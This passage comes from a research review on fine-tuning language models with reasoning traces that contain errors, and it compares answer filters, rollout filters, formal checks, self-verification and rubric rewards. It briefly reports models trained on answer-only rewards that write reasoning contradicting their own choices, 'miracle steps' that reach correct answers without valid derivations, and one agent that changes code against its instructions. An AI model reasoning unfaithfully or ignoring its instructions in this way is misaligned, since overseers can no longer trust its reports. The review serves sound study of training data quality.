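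The human solutions were also a weak baseline. After training on them, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH, the same as it scored without that training when its prompt included four worked examples.

The researchers propose two reasons for their result. The first is that traces from a related model are closer to what the smaller model would write. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces, so the traces were more predictable to it. To test this explanation, the researchers had the large model rephrase the human solutions without changing their content. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, the 9B model's best result with any training set. This is good evidence that wording matters. But rephrasing made the solutions only slightly more predictable, so predictability may not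 be the full explanation.

The second reason is that a trace with a wrong answer can be mostly right. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces and ten answer-matched traces from the large model. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, while four of the answer-matched traces were fundamentally flawed. One of those four was for a problem about how many ways there are to choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, with English and at least one mathematics course included. The trace reached the correct answer, 9, by luck, because it counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times under different descriptions and missed the six with only one.

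A further experiment shows how much the steps matter. The researchers had the large model write deliberately bad traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with answer-matched traces.

| Share of deliberately bad traces | Gemma-2-2B on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The starting loss was nearly the same for every mixture, so style can't explain the decline. The researchers describe the model as tolerant of moderate errors because, with 25% bad traces, it still did as well as with human solutions, but it also lost more than a fifth of its accuracy. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19% accuracy, compared with 8% for deliberately bad ones, although neither set contained any right answers. The valid steps in the ordinary traces are the most likely reason for the gap.

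### The cost of a smaller training set

Filtering also removes data, which can hurt the model more than the errors do. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a clear case in *Hint Tuning*. To get the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking to write less, they had it write a trace for each of 1,000 difficult problems, then shortened each trace to the part that a related model without long reasoning needed to reach the right answer. If that model failed even with long hints from the trace, they kept the whole trace.

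Only 421 of the 1,000 traces had correct answers. A model trained on all of them scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another school competition, while one trained on only the 421 correct traces scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning process can matter more than the final answer.

The evidence for this is weak. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same method on the same model scored 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. That HMMT score differs by about 20 points from the one in this comparison, which is as large as the filter's apparent effect. Training on either set also left the model far below its original AIME score of 73.3%.

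The filter also changed the quantity and difficulty of the data. It removed 579 examples, including most of the very long traces on hard problems. Training on 421 traces drawn at random from the full set would have shown how much of the drop in performance came from having less data.

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. It compares answer-matched traces from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, using three samples from the smaller model for every one from the larger because the smaller takes about a third as much compute to run. In a manual check of 50 solutions from each, the smaller model's false-positive rate on MATH was 7 percentage points higher. But with 30 samples per problem against the larger model's 10, its traces covered 6% more problems and included more than twice as many distinct solutions to each.

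Models trained on the smaller model's traces did better on MATH than those trained on the larger model's. Even Gemma2-27B did better when trained on them than on its own traces, by a relative 5.8% at the lower sampling budget and 4.3% at the higher one. But the smaller model's traces were worse training data when both models generated the same number of samples, so their advantage came from the larger number of traces, which outweighed the extra false positives.

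That advantage also depended on the answer filter. Without it, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions had wrong answers, and training on the larger model's data worked slightly better. When trained on unfiltered solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, two of three models did better with 5 solutions per problem than with 35. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of bad solutions among the 35.

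Stricter quality checks can have mixed effects for the same reason. For *ZGCM-1*, developers used stricter checks on quality, style and capability to cut a broadly filtered set of 1.83 million examples to 1.15 million. The average score on six tests rose from 68.0% to 68.8%, but the MATH-500 score fell from 77.6% to 75.4%. Developers have also knowingly accepted false positives. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024), a set of 1.8 million maths solutions, shows one and leaves filtering them out to future work.

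### Traces that a model can ignore

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, kept the final answers right and changed only the traces. Their main task, CoTemp QA, consists of questions about events that overlap in time. One question lists a man's employers with dates, and the model has to find where else he worked while employed at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace names the relation in time ("during") and the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact, but the right answer still follows it.

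After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.2-1B cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". The table gives final-answer accuracy on this task and two others. MARCO has real search queries with long passages, and bAbI has simple invented stories.

| Task | Model | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
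| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on incorrect traces gave clearly better results than training on correct ones only for the two small models on CoTemp QA, and those models' intermediate steps got worse. After training on incorrect traces, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation in 20% of its traces and the right fact in 57%, compared with 47% and 79% after training on correct ones.

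The column without traces suggests why wrong steps did so little damage. In five of the seven rows, models did better with no trace than with correct ones, so they could find most answers directly in the passage. A model can then learn to write a meaningless trace and ignore it when answering. Bhambri and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn the structure of a trace and ignore its meaning. In the models trained on incorrect traces, they found no significant relation between the correctness of the trace and that of the answer.

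In mathematics, a model's answer tends to depend more on its working, because a long calculation builds on earlier results. Some step scores are also puzzling. On MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B picked the right passage more often after training on incorrect traces (52.5%) than on correct ones (40.6%), which casts some doubt on how well the scores measure understanding.

The same study includes answer-matched traces from DeepSeek's R1, a large reasoning model. These long, rambling traces gave the best final accuracy in every model tested except Qwen3-8B, ahead of the short traces that were correct by construction. The two kinds of trace also differ greatly in length and content, so we can't attribute the result to their correctness.

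### Scattered errors and errors carried forward

An error does more damage if later steps build on it. Havrilla and Iyer (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*. They used a program to write out arithmetic step by step, which let them control every error, and trained Pythia-410m, a small model, on 20,000 of these traces per task.

Take 27 + 15. A correct trace adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and ends with 42. The researchers introduced errors in two ways:

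- **Static noise** changes digits after the program has finished. The trace might have 7 + 5 = 19, but the next line still writes 2 and carries 1.
- **Dynamic noise** changes a value during the calculation. If 7 + 5 becomes 13, the program writes 3, carries 1 and ends with 43.

With static noise, the model learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every training trace were wrong, and failed only at 90%. With dynamic noise, changing more than half of the values destroyed performance on every task, and changing about 30% was enough to hurt performance on finding the median of a list. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one carried-over error can make many later digits wrong.

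Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can look back at several earlier steps, so one bad line doesn't mislead it. Digit frequencies also help explain the result. If 70% of digits change at random to one of the nine others, the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit only about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the model can't learn which one is right. These frequencies can't be the full explanation, because models trained only on final answers lost accuracy steadily as the share of corrupted examples grew.

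Random errors rarely outnumber correct steps because they differ from one another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training traces contain a wrong step. If the errors are scattered over many kinds of step, the right step remains the most common one in nearly every situation. But if all 100 misread "at most", and only 120 of the problems contain that phrase, the misreading is much more common than the correct reading. The error rate is 10% in both cases, and the average score might hardly differ, because 88% of problems don't contain the phrase.

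This also helps explain why the steps that Setlur and colleagues inserted did harm even though later steps didn't use them. The inserted steps were plausible mistakes that tended to lead the model to wrong answers, whereas a model can't learn a reusable habit from a randomly changed digit.

Filtering traces by their final answer removes most errors that later steps build on, since those errors usually change the answer. If the reference answer is wrong, the filter instead tends to keep traces with such errors, because a trace normally has to carry an error through to the end to match a wrong answer.

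### Errors followed by a correction

Many traces from current reasoning models contain a false start that the model detects and abandons, so the wrong steps are not presented as valid. Deng and colleagues build such traces deliberately with a method called TrajFusion, which uses the failed attempts that RFT discards.

Suppose a model forgets the two scheduling conflicts in the German course problem and ends with 19.5 students. TrajFusion could put this attempt at the start of a training example, add a remark that the result needs another look, and finish with the sound Trace 1. The number of failed attempts in an example is

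$$k(x) = \min\big(k_{\max}, \lfloor \alpha\, r(x)\, u(x) \rfloor\big)$$

where r is the share of the 16 sampled attempts that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers among them, and α is a setting. With α = 1 and half the attempts failing, a problem with five different wrong answers gets two failed attempts. If every failure ends in the same wrong answer, it gets none, and the example is an ordinary RFT trace.

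Deng and colleagues compared this with RFT on the same problems and the same correct solutions. The figures are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Training examples | RFT | TrajFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2% | 52.3% |

The loss covers the failed attempts too, so the model does learn to write mistakes. In a false positive, the reasoning continues from the mistake without correcting it, and the model learns to do the same. TrajFusion examples instead teach the model to stop after a mistake and try again, so it has a chance to recover if it makes the same mistake on a new problem.

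Variety among the errors also helped. With about 1.1 failed attempts per example, Llama-3-8B scored 43.2% on MATH when the attempts had different wrong answers and 40.7% when they had the most common wrong answer. The responses were also about a third shorter. Adding more errors stopped helping once the maximum reached about four per example.

Some of the gain may have little to do with learning from errors. TrajFusion examples contain more text than RFT examples, and a model that has learned to retry gets more than one chance at a test problem. Training on pairs of correct solutions joined by the same kind of remark would help separate these effects. The method also helps least when the teacher model has a fixed misconception. Deng and colleagues found problems on which the teacher failed often and reached nearly the same wrong answer each time, and the formula selects few errors for those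 problems.

### Long agent tasks

Unfiltered traces did severe damage in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a study of agents that write software. GLM-4.6, a large open model, worked through chains of up to five related code changes from real projects. Its traces averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls in the main dataset. The same model then judged each finished change against the one the human developers had made. A trace passed if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the model could use the judge's comments to revise its work up to three times.

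The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on its own traces with and without this filter.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Unfiltered traces | Filtered traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 60.8% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 15.7% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 52.2% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 67.5% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 6.2% | 4.6% | 16.9% |
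| Average | 40.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% |

Training on unfiltered traces halved the average score. The paper lists 1,181 tasks for both the filtered and unfiltered versions, so a smaller training set is unlikely to be the cause. Filtering helped mainly by preventing this damage, since the filtered traces raised the average by only 1.6 points over the untrained model, and most of that gain came from SciCode.

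The size of the collapse is surprising, because training a model on its own unfiltered samples should change little on average. One possible reason is that the training tasks were much longer than most of the test tasks. An early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it, and the agent may spend many steps on repeated failures. Training on those steps could teach it to act as if it were already stuck. The fall from 61% to 9% on SWE-bench suggests that some basic part of the agent's behaviour broke, but the study doesn't identify which.

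This is evidence for filtering by outcome, not for checking steps. The judge evaluated the finished change, so false positives could still pass. The accepted traces may also contain many errors that the agent corrected during the rounds of revision.

Models can also get worse on shorter tasks. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning with 75% of the candidate answers replaced by wrong ones left the model 4.4 points below its starting point. With the paper's own method, the wrong answers lowered the score by only 1.9 points, and the model stayed 3.3 points above its starting point. In that method, a slowly updated copy of the model sees the candidate solution, and the model learns from the copy's predictions instead of imitating the solution. In *OptiMind* (2025), which trains models to turn business problems into mathematical optimisation problems, fine-tuning on the original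 data lowered the score from 68.2 to 57.9, while the full data recipe raised it to 81.7.

### Comparing like with like

These results conflict less than they seem to. When training on flawed traces gave better results, the alternative data usually had another disadvantage, such as an unfamiliar style, fewer examples or easier problems. When the traces came from the same model and the amount of data was similar, training on the better traces usually gave better results, as on Countdown and in the software tasks. The main exceptions are GSM8K, where the problems may have differed, and CoTemp QA, where the small models hardly needed the trace.

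Most of these studies also judged models only by their final answers, but Bansal and colleagues checked the reasoning. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro look for false positives, meaning correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, in the trained models' solutions to MATH problems, and averaged three rounds of judging. The false-positive rates of models trained on the weaker generator's traces were no higher than those of the other models, even though their training data contained more false positives.

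That is probably the strongest evidence against the worry, because it measures the reasoning directly. But the two training sets differed by only about 7 percentage points, an estimate based on 50 solutions from each generator. If the models had copied that difference, a model judge could easily have missed it. The result makes it unlikely that training greatly amplifies ordinary false positives, but it doesn't show whether removing them all would improve the reasoning.

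*QED-Nano* (2026), by contrast, suggests that filtering out flawed traces can help when the reasoning itself is graded. Its developers trained a four-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, and training on 4,300 correct solutions produced higher-scoring proofs than training on the full set of 7,500. But the smaller set also had only one solution per problem, so the gain could come from less repetition rather than fewer errors.

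## Does training on verified reasoning work better?

In most experiments, training on reasoning that has passed a check raises final-answer accuracy by a few percentage points. It is less clear that the trained models reason better, because most of these experiments graded only answers. The largest reported improvements in reasoning come from reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning steps, and the size of these improvements depends partly on who grades the reasoning.

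### What the checks can catch

*EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a false positive from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 model-written maths solutions. In the problem, Jerry takes two antacids that weigh 2 grams each and contain 5% zinc, then x smaller ones that weigh 1 gram each and contain 15% zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. The trace counts only one of the larger antacids, so it gets 0.1 grams of zinc from them instead of 0.2 and arrives at x = 3.67. It then rounds down to 3, the right answer, on the grounds that nobody can take a fraction of an antacid.

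A script that recomputes the equations finds nothing wrong here, because 2 × 0.05 is 0.1 and 0.55 / 0.15 is about 3.67. Other checks could catch the mistake, but only under certain conditions.

| Check | What it tests | When it catches the missing antacid |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Whether a language model finds a mistake in the steps | If the judge notices that Jerry took two |
| Rollouts from partial solutions | How often a model reaches the stored answer from each point | If most continuations don't round 3.67 down to 3 |
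| Rubric | Whether the trace meets a marking scheme for this problem | If the scheme asks for 0.2 grams |
| Logic solver | Whether each conclusion follows from stated premises | If the premises don't already include the 0.1 grams |
| Proof assistant | Whether a formal version of each step is valid | If the formal version includes both antacids |

Logic solvers and proof assistants can prove that a reasoning step is valid, but they work on a formal version of the step, which a language model usually writes. If that model also leaves out the second antacid, the formal version can be valid even though the original step is wrong.

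### Keeping traces that steadily help

*EntroCoT* uses rollouts. It extends the idea behind Setlur and colleagues' step advantages to whole datasets, and works like this:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads a trace and computes how uncertain it is about each next token. The measure is the entropy, $H_i = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where v runs over the possible tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain, and high where the solution could go several ways.
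2. A program cuts the trace into five segments at points of high entropy. It spreads the cuts out, so that they don't cluster in one passage.
3. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, continues the solution eight times from the end of each of the first four segments. It never sees the fifth segment, which might give the answer away.
4. The filter keeps the trace if the success rate never falls from one cut to the next, that is, if a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ ≤ a₄.

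A trace from which the small model never succeeds would satisfy this rule, because its four success rates are all zero and so never fall. Li and colleagues put such traces in a separate group, which they describe as very hard problems or harmful traces, and don't train on them.

The filter kept 344,000 of the 395,000 MetaMathQA traces and 480,000 of the 859,000 in NuminaMath. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after fine-tuning. It also includes results for two variants of the method that choose the cuts differently.

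| Model and dataset | All traces | Full method | Cuts not spread out | Random cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 25.9% | 28.3% | 25.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 32.5% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 40.9% | 46.1% | 39.2% | 40.7% |

The full method raised the average score across six benchmarks by between 2.3 and 5.2 points. Without AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, the gains are between 1.3 and 3.6 points.

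Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of reasoning matters more than the quantity of data. They didn't run the obvious control, training on a random subset of the same size, but the variant with random cuts comes close. It kept a similar number of traces (332,000 and 515,000) and presumably also set aside most problems that the small model could never solve. Its results ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.7, so a smaller or easier training set probably doesn't explain the full method's gains.

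But the same result makes the method look fragile. If the filter mainly removed false steps, it should find many of them wherever the cuts fell. Li and colleagues reply that a random cut often lands after an error and its correction, so the success rate never drops. That could be right, but it needs a direct test, such as having people check the traces each version removed.

The rule measures how useful a trace is to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and eight rollouts measure this only roughly. If a trace is sound and the small model's chance of success is 50% at every cut, the four measured rates will still vary by chance and satisfy the rule only about 11% of the time. If the chance of success is 99% at every cut, the trace passes about 79% of the time. The filter therefore favours problems that the small model nearly always solves, which may be why it kept 87% of MetaMathQA but only 56% of the harder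 NuminaMath.

It also can't detect a wrong reference answer. A trace that leads step by step to a wrong reference answer makes that answer increasingly likely, so the trace's "success" rate rises. The benchmarks graded only final answers, so the study doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models made fewer false steps.

### Formal checks before fine-tuning

*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used Lean, a proof assistant, to check solutions. Two versions of GPT-4o solved new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and GPT-4o translated each solution into Lean's formal language. When Lean couldn't run a translation, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again, up to five times. This raised the share of runnable translations from 60% to 87%.

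The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on different parts of the data. For DPO, the preference training described earlier, they paired a verified and a rejected solution to the same problem.

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| SFT on verified solutions | 81.6% |
| SFT on rejected solutions | 80.9% |
| SFT on both | 82.2% |
| SFT on verified solutions, then DPO | 83.8% |
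| SFT on both, then DPO | 79.6% |

SFT on verified solutions beat SFT on rejected ones by 0.7 points, or nine problems out of about 1,300, which could easily be chance. The training sets weren't matched for size, and none of the SFT versions improved on the original model. The model could already solve most GSM8K problems, so there was little room for any training data to help. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that SFT on formally verified traces works better.

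The check was more useful for preference training. The model trained on verified solutions and then on pairs beat the original by 1.4 points, and two repeats with different random choices gave nearly the same score. Starting from SFT on both verified and rejected solutions lowered the final score by four points. Leang and colleagues suggest that the two stages conflicted because the model first learned to imitate rejected solutions and then to avoid them. They graded only final answers on these tests.

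*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a logic solver to reasoning in ordinary language. A step such as "Tom is Ann's father, so he is her parent" relies on the unstated assumption that fathers are parents. LogicTrack has the model state its premises, assumptions and conclusion separately, and another model call translates them into logical formulas. The solver then adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises. If this produces a contradiction, the conclusion follows.

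When a step fails, the model goes back and writes a different one. Hu and colleagues used about 6,000 of the resulting traces for SFT. Each trace contains the failed step, a marker for going back, and a replacement that passed. After training, average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from roughly 57% to 68% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 50% to 63% for Mistral-7B, and from 69% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B.

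Another reported score weights each correct answer by the share of its steps that the solver could verify. It rose after training for all three models, including from 32% to 39% for Llama. However, the score also rises when a model just gets more answers right. Dividing it by accuracy gives the average share of verified steps in correct answers, which stayed near 57% for Llama, rose from about 50% to 54% for Qwen, and fell from about 64% to 55% for Mistral. If the score counts steps that the model later replaced, the figures after training are somewhat too low. Even so, they don't show that correct answers came with clearly sounder reasoning.

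The study didn't train a model on answer-matched traces from the same problems, so the accuracy gains could come from practice on the benchmarks' own training problems. Its main control removed the failed steps and the markers from the training data. The version that kept them had a higher share of verified steps on every benchmark. This comparison supports Hu and colleagues' claim that models benefit from seeing errors corrected, but it doesn't measure how much the solver contributed.

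### Removing steps instead of traces

Slinko and colleagues offer the best-matched comparison in fine-tuning, because some of their training sets contain the same traces. Their method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, leaves a failed attempt intact but excludes from the loss any step that a critic model labels a mistake. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on traces from a stronger model and tested it on 500 real software issues, repeating each experiment seven times.

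| Training traces | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 27.7% |
| 5,000 failed, mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful (ordinary RFT) | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, mistakes masked | 32.2% |

Masking the mistakes gained 2.0 points with failed traces alone and 3.7 points with both kinds. The amount and difficulty of the data can't explain these gains, since only the loss differed. The advantage over ordinary RFT was only 1.3 points and required twice as many traces.

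Most of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model, even when that model failed. In 20 failed traces the researchers read, at most 24% of the steps went in a wrong direction. The rest were useful exploration and harmless actions.

This is good evidence that a model can learn bad steps and that a critic can prevent some of the damage. But Slinko and colleagues masked steps only in failed traces. Successful traces contain mistakes too. In one, the agent began changing code before reproducing the bug, against its instructions. Masking such steps in successful traces would directly test the harm done by false positives. The test suite checked only the finished code, so the result also doesn't show whether the agents made fewer mistakes along the way.

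### Models that check their own solutions

A developer without reference answers can have the model check its own work. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways. In one check, the model reconstructed the question from the solution and compared it with the original. This might catch some misreadings, since a solution to a misread question should point back to the wrong question. The other two checks looked for factual or logical errors and for a correct result. The model made each judgement five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

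Fine-tuning on the surviving solutions raised accuracy from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, an average gain of 8.4 points. A simpler filter that checked only whether the solution was correct, also with five votes, gave an average gain of 4.9 points. On programming problems, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while the best filtered sets improved it by 4 to 7 points.

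These results suggest that a model's judgement can improve its own training data. They don't include a comparison with answer matching, and the training sets differed in size because stricter filters kept fewer solutions. The filters probably also changed the mix of problems, since a model is more likely to approve its solutions to problems it finds easy. Lee and Liang measured only final answers, and they warn that the method could reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

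Unanimous voting increases that risk in one respect. If a judge votes five times independently, a mistake it misses half the time passes all five votes only 3% of the time, while a mistake it misses 95% of the time passes 77% of the time. Strict voting therefore removes most of the mistakes that the judge sometimes catches and leaves most of those it consistently misses.

### Rewarding sound steps

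Reinforcement learning allows a closer comparison, because researchers can keep the problems and starting model the same and change only the reward. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and about 9,000 maths problems. One version of the model received a reward for a correct final answer, and the other for a high mark on a rubric.

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. In the example it worked from, a proof that four points form a square, the rubric gives one point for a plan, six for establishing the necessary properties and three for the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal loses marks, because the shape could be a rhombus. A four-billion-parameter model learned to imitate Gemini's marking of sample solutions and then supplied the rewards.

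The researchers then had Gemini check the reasoning in up to 1,024 correct or incorrect attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, Gemini accepted at least one solution as sound for 26.7% of problems with the answer-trained model and 62.6% with the rubric-trained one. By final answers alone, the scores were about 58% and 84%, so training with the rubric improved answers as well as reasoning.

The kinds of false positive also changed. Miracle steps, in which a correct result appears without a valid derivation, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Cases of neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that had no effect on the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. These counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they omit any flaws it missed when grading with the rubric.

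People also labelled a sample of correct-answer solutions from both models, and their labels show a much smaller change.

| Human verdict on correct-answer solutions | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| False positive | 152 | 153 |
| False-positive share | 38% | 33% |

The rubric-trained model produced more solutions with sound reasoning, but just as many false positives. Its lower false-positive share (33% compared with 38%) could be due to chance. However, it appears to have answered more questions correctly (139 compared with 121), and the additional questions were probably harder, which would raise its false-positive share. The human labels still suggest that rewarding answers through rubrics mainly helps a model solve more problems with sound reasoning, and does less to remove flawed reasoning from solutions that reach correct answers.

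Both versions were trained on the same problems, but the answer-trained model received nothing comparable to the rubrics, which contain a strong model's view of what a solution to each problem needs. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the value of the rubric format from that of Gemini's knowledge. The trained marker also gave full scores to some flawed solutions. These false positives made up 17.6% of its full scores, which was better than the alternatives they tried, including a general-purpose model for scoring steps.

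Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoided model judges by choosing claims that a program can check. The main task was finding the best move in a chess position. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial traces with a fixed format, in which each candidate move comes with claims about captures, checks, the likely continuation and the chance of winning. During reinforcement learning, a program compared these claims with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward combined the quality of the move with the accuracy of the claims, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model was worst at.

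They also applied the method to GSM8K, where the program checked the arithmetic and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the working. In the table, both versions of each model start from the same fine-tuning.

| Model and measure | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for answers and claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best move found | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, chosen move has the highest claimed chance of winning | 72.1% | 97.8% |
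| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, best move found | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chosen move has the highest claimed chance of winning | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K answers correct | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, correct arithmetic steps | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, answer matches the working | 62.1% | 88.9% |

Here the reasoning improved a great deal, but the answers barely improved. Before reinforcement learning, both chess models chose the move they had rated highest more than 96% of the time. Training on answers alone improved their moves but made their explanations worse, and the Llama model ended up contradicting its own analysis on more than two thirds of positions. This is some of the clearest evidence that rewarding only answers can damage the written reasoning, and Kim and colleagues show that a suitable reward prevents this damage.

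The data in this comparison were well matched. However, most of the measures of reasoning are close to what the reward measured, so we would expect scores on them to improve. A trace can also contain true claims about a position that weren't the reason for the move. The nearly identical accuracy suggests that the models could find good moves without writing an accurate analysis.

### When the check is wrong

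Checking a solution can be hard even for people. To illustrate reasoning errors, Li and colleagues print a problem that gives a table of the days when three people can't attend a meeting and asks which day most of them can. The trace counts the absences on each day and picks Wednesday, which has the fewest. This method is valid, but the trace miscounts the absences on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Li and colleagues instead say its fundamental error is counting the people who can't attend rather than those who can.

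Model judges can make the same mistakes as the models they judge, or as one another. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on 200 written proofs, half of them with errors. The models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs, and all four failed on the same 26. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect all four to fail together on less than one proof. Some of the 26 may have wrong reference labels, but a developer who relied on agreement between these judges would get no warning about the rest.

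Formal checks make a different kind of mistake, because they can reject sound reasoning when its formal version is wrong. In *LeanPRM*, a model writes a proof in which each sentence is paired with a step in Lean. Lean finds the first step that fails, and another model call is used to judge whether the fault lies in the mathematics or only in the formal version. The fault is only in the formal version if, for instance, a proof correctly uses the fact that a equals b, but the Lean step replaces b with a instead of a with b.

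The researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge rejected steps without seeing their labels, 30 from each of six classes. In the four classes that concern the formal version, it judged between 77% and 93% of the steps to be sound. In each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 to be sound. In a separate sample of whole proofs, it disputed only 1 of 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. These rates are approximate because the judge is a model, but the difference between accepted and rejected proofs is large.

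An acceptance from such a check is therefore much stronger evidence than a rejection. If a developer is only selecting traces for SFT, wrong rejections mainly waste data, although they may also leave too few examples of reasoning that is hard to formalise. They do more harm in preference training, where a sound but rejected trace becomes an example of what to avoid. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure concerned only the formal version, about a third of the incorrect proofs.

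Training on the remaining labels still raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy at judging the 200 proofs from 48% to 75%, compared with 60% after the same amount of training on human labels. On ProcessBench, the human labels gave the better result. These experiments trained models to check proofs, not write them, so they don't show how the labels would affect a model's own reasoning.

Lean can also accept a wrong solution if the translation is unfaithful. Leang and colleagues had a mathematics graduate check 54 solutions, and Lean's verdict matched the graduate's on 46. The model o1-mini, judging the same solutions without Lean, matched on 35. On this small sample, Lean was clearly more accurate than the model judge but still wrong about one time in seven.

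### What developers report doing

Published training reports mostly describe answer checks, as in *Nemotron-Math*. Some, such as *ZGCM-1*, also describe a review by a model. Slinko and colleagues took their traces from SWE-smith, a software dataset that kept only runs that passed the tests and discarded about 61%. None of these filters proves that each step is valid.

The compute and money required are probably one reason. *EntroCoT* needs up to 32 continuations per trace, or about 27 million for NuminaMath, and Li and colleagues ran them on 96 GPUs. Leang and colleagues spent about $50 on every 300 examples. The critic in Step Rejection Fine-Tuning needs only one model call per trace, which takes little compute compared with generating the trace.

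Slinko and colleagues note that developers have to adjust the critic for each dataset, because a lenient critic leaves harmful steps in the training data and a strict one removes useful steps. To find the right balance, developers need some independent way to tell which steps are bad, such as a sample that people have checked.
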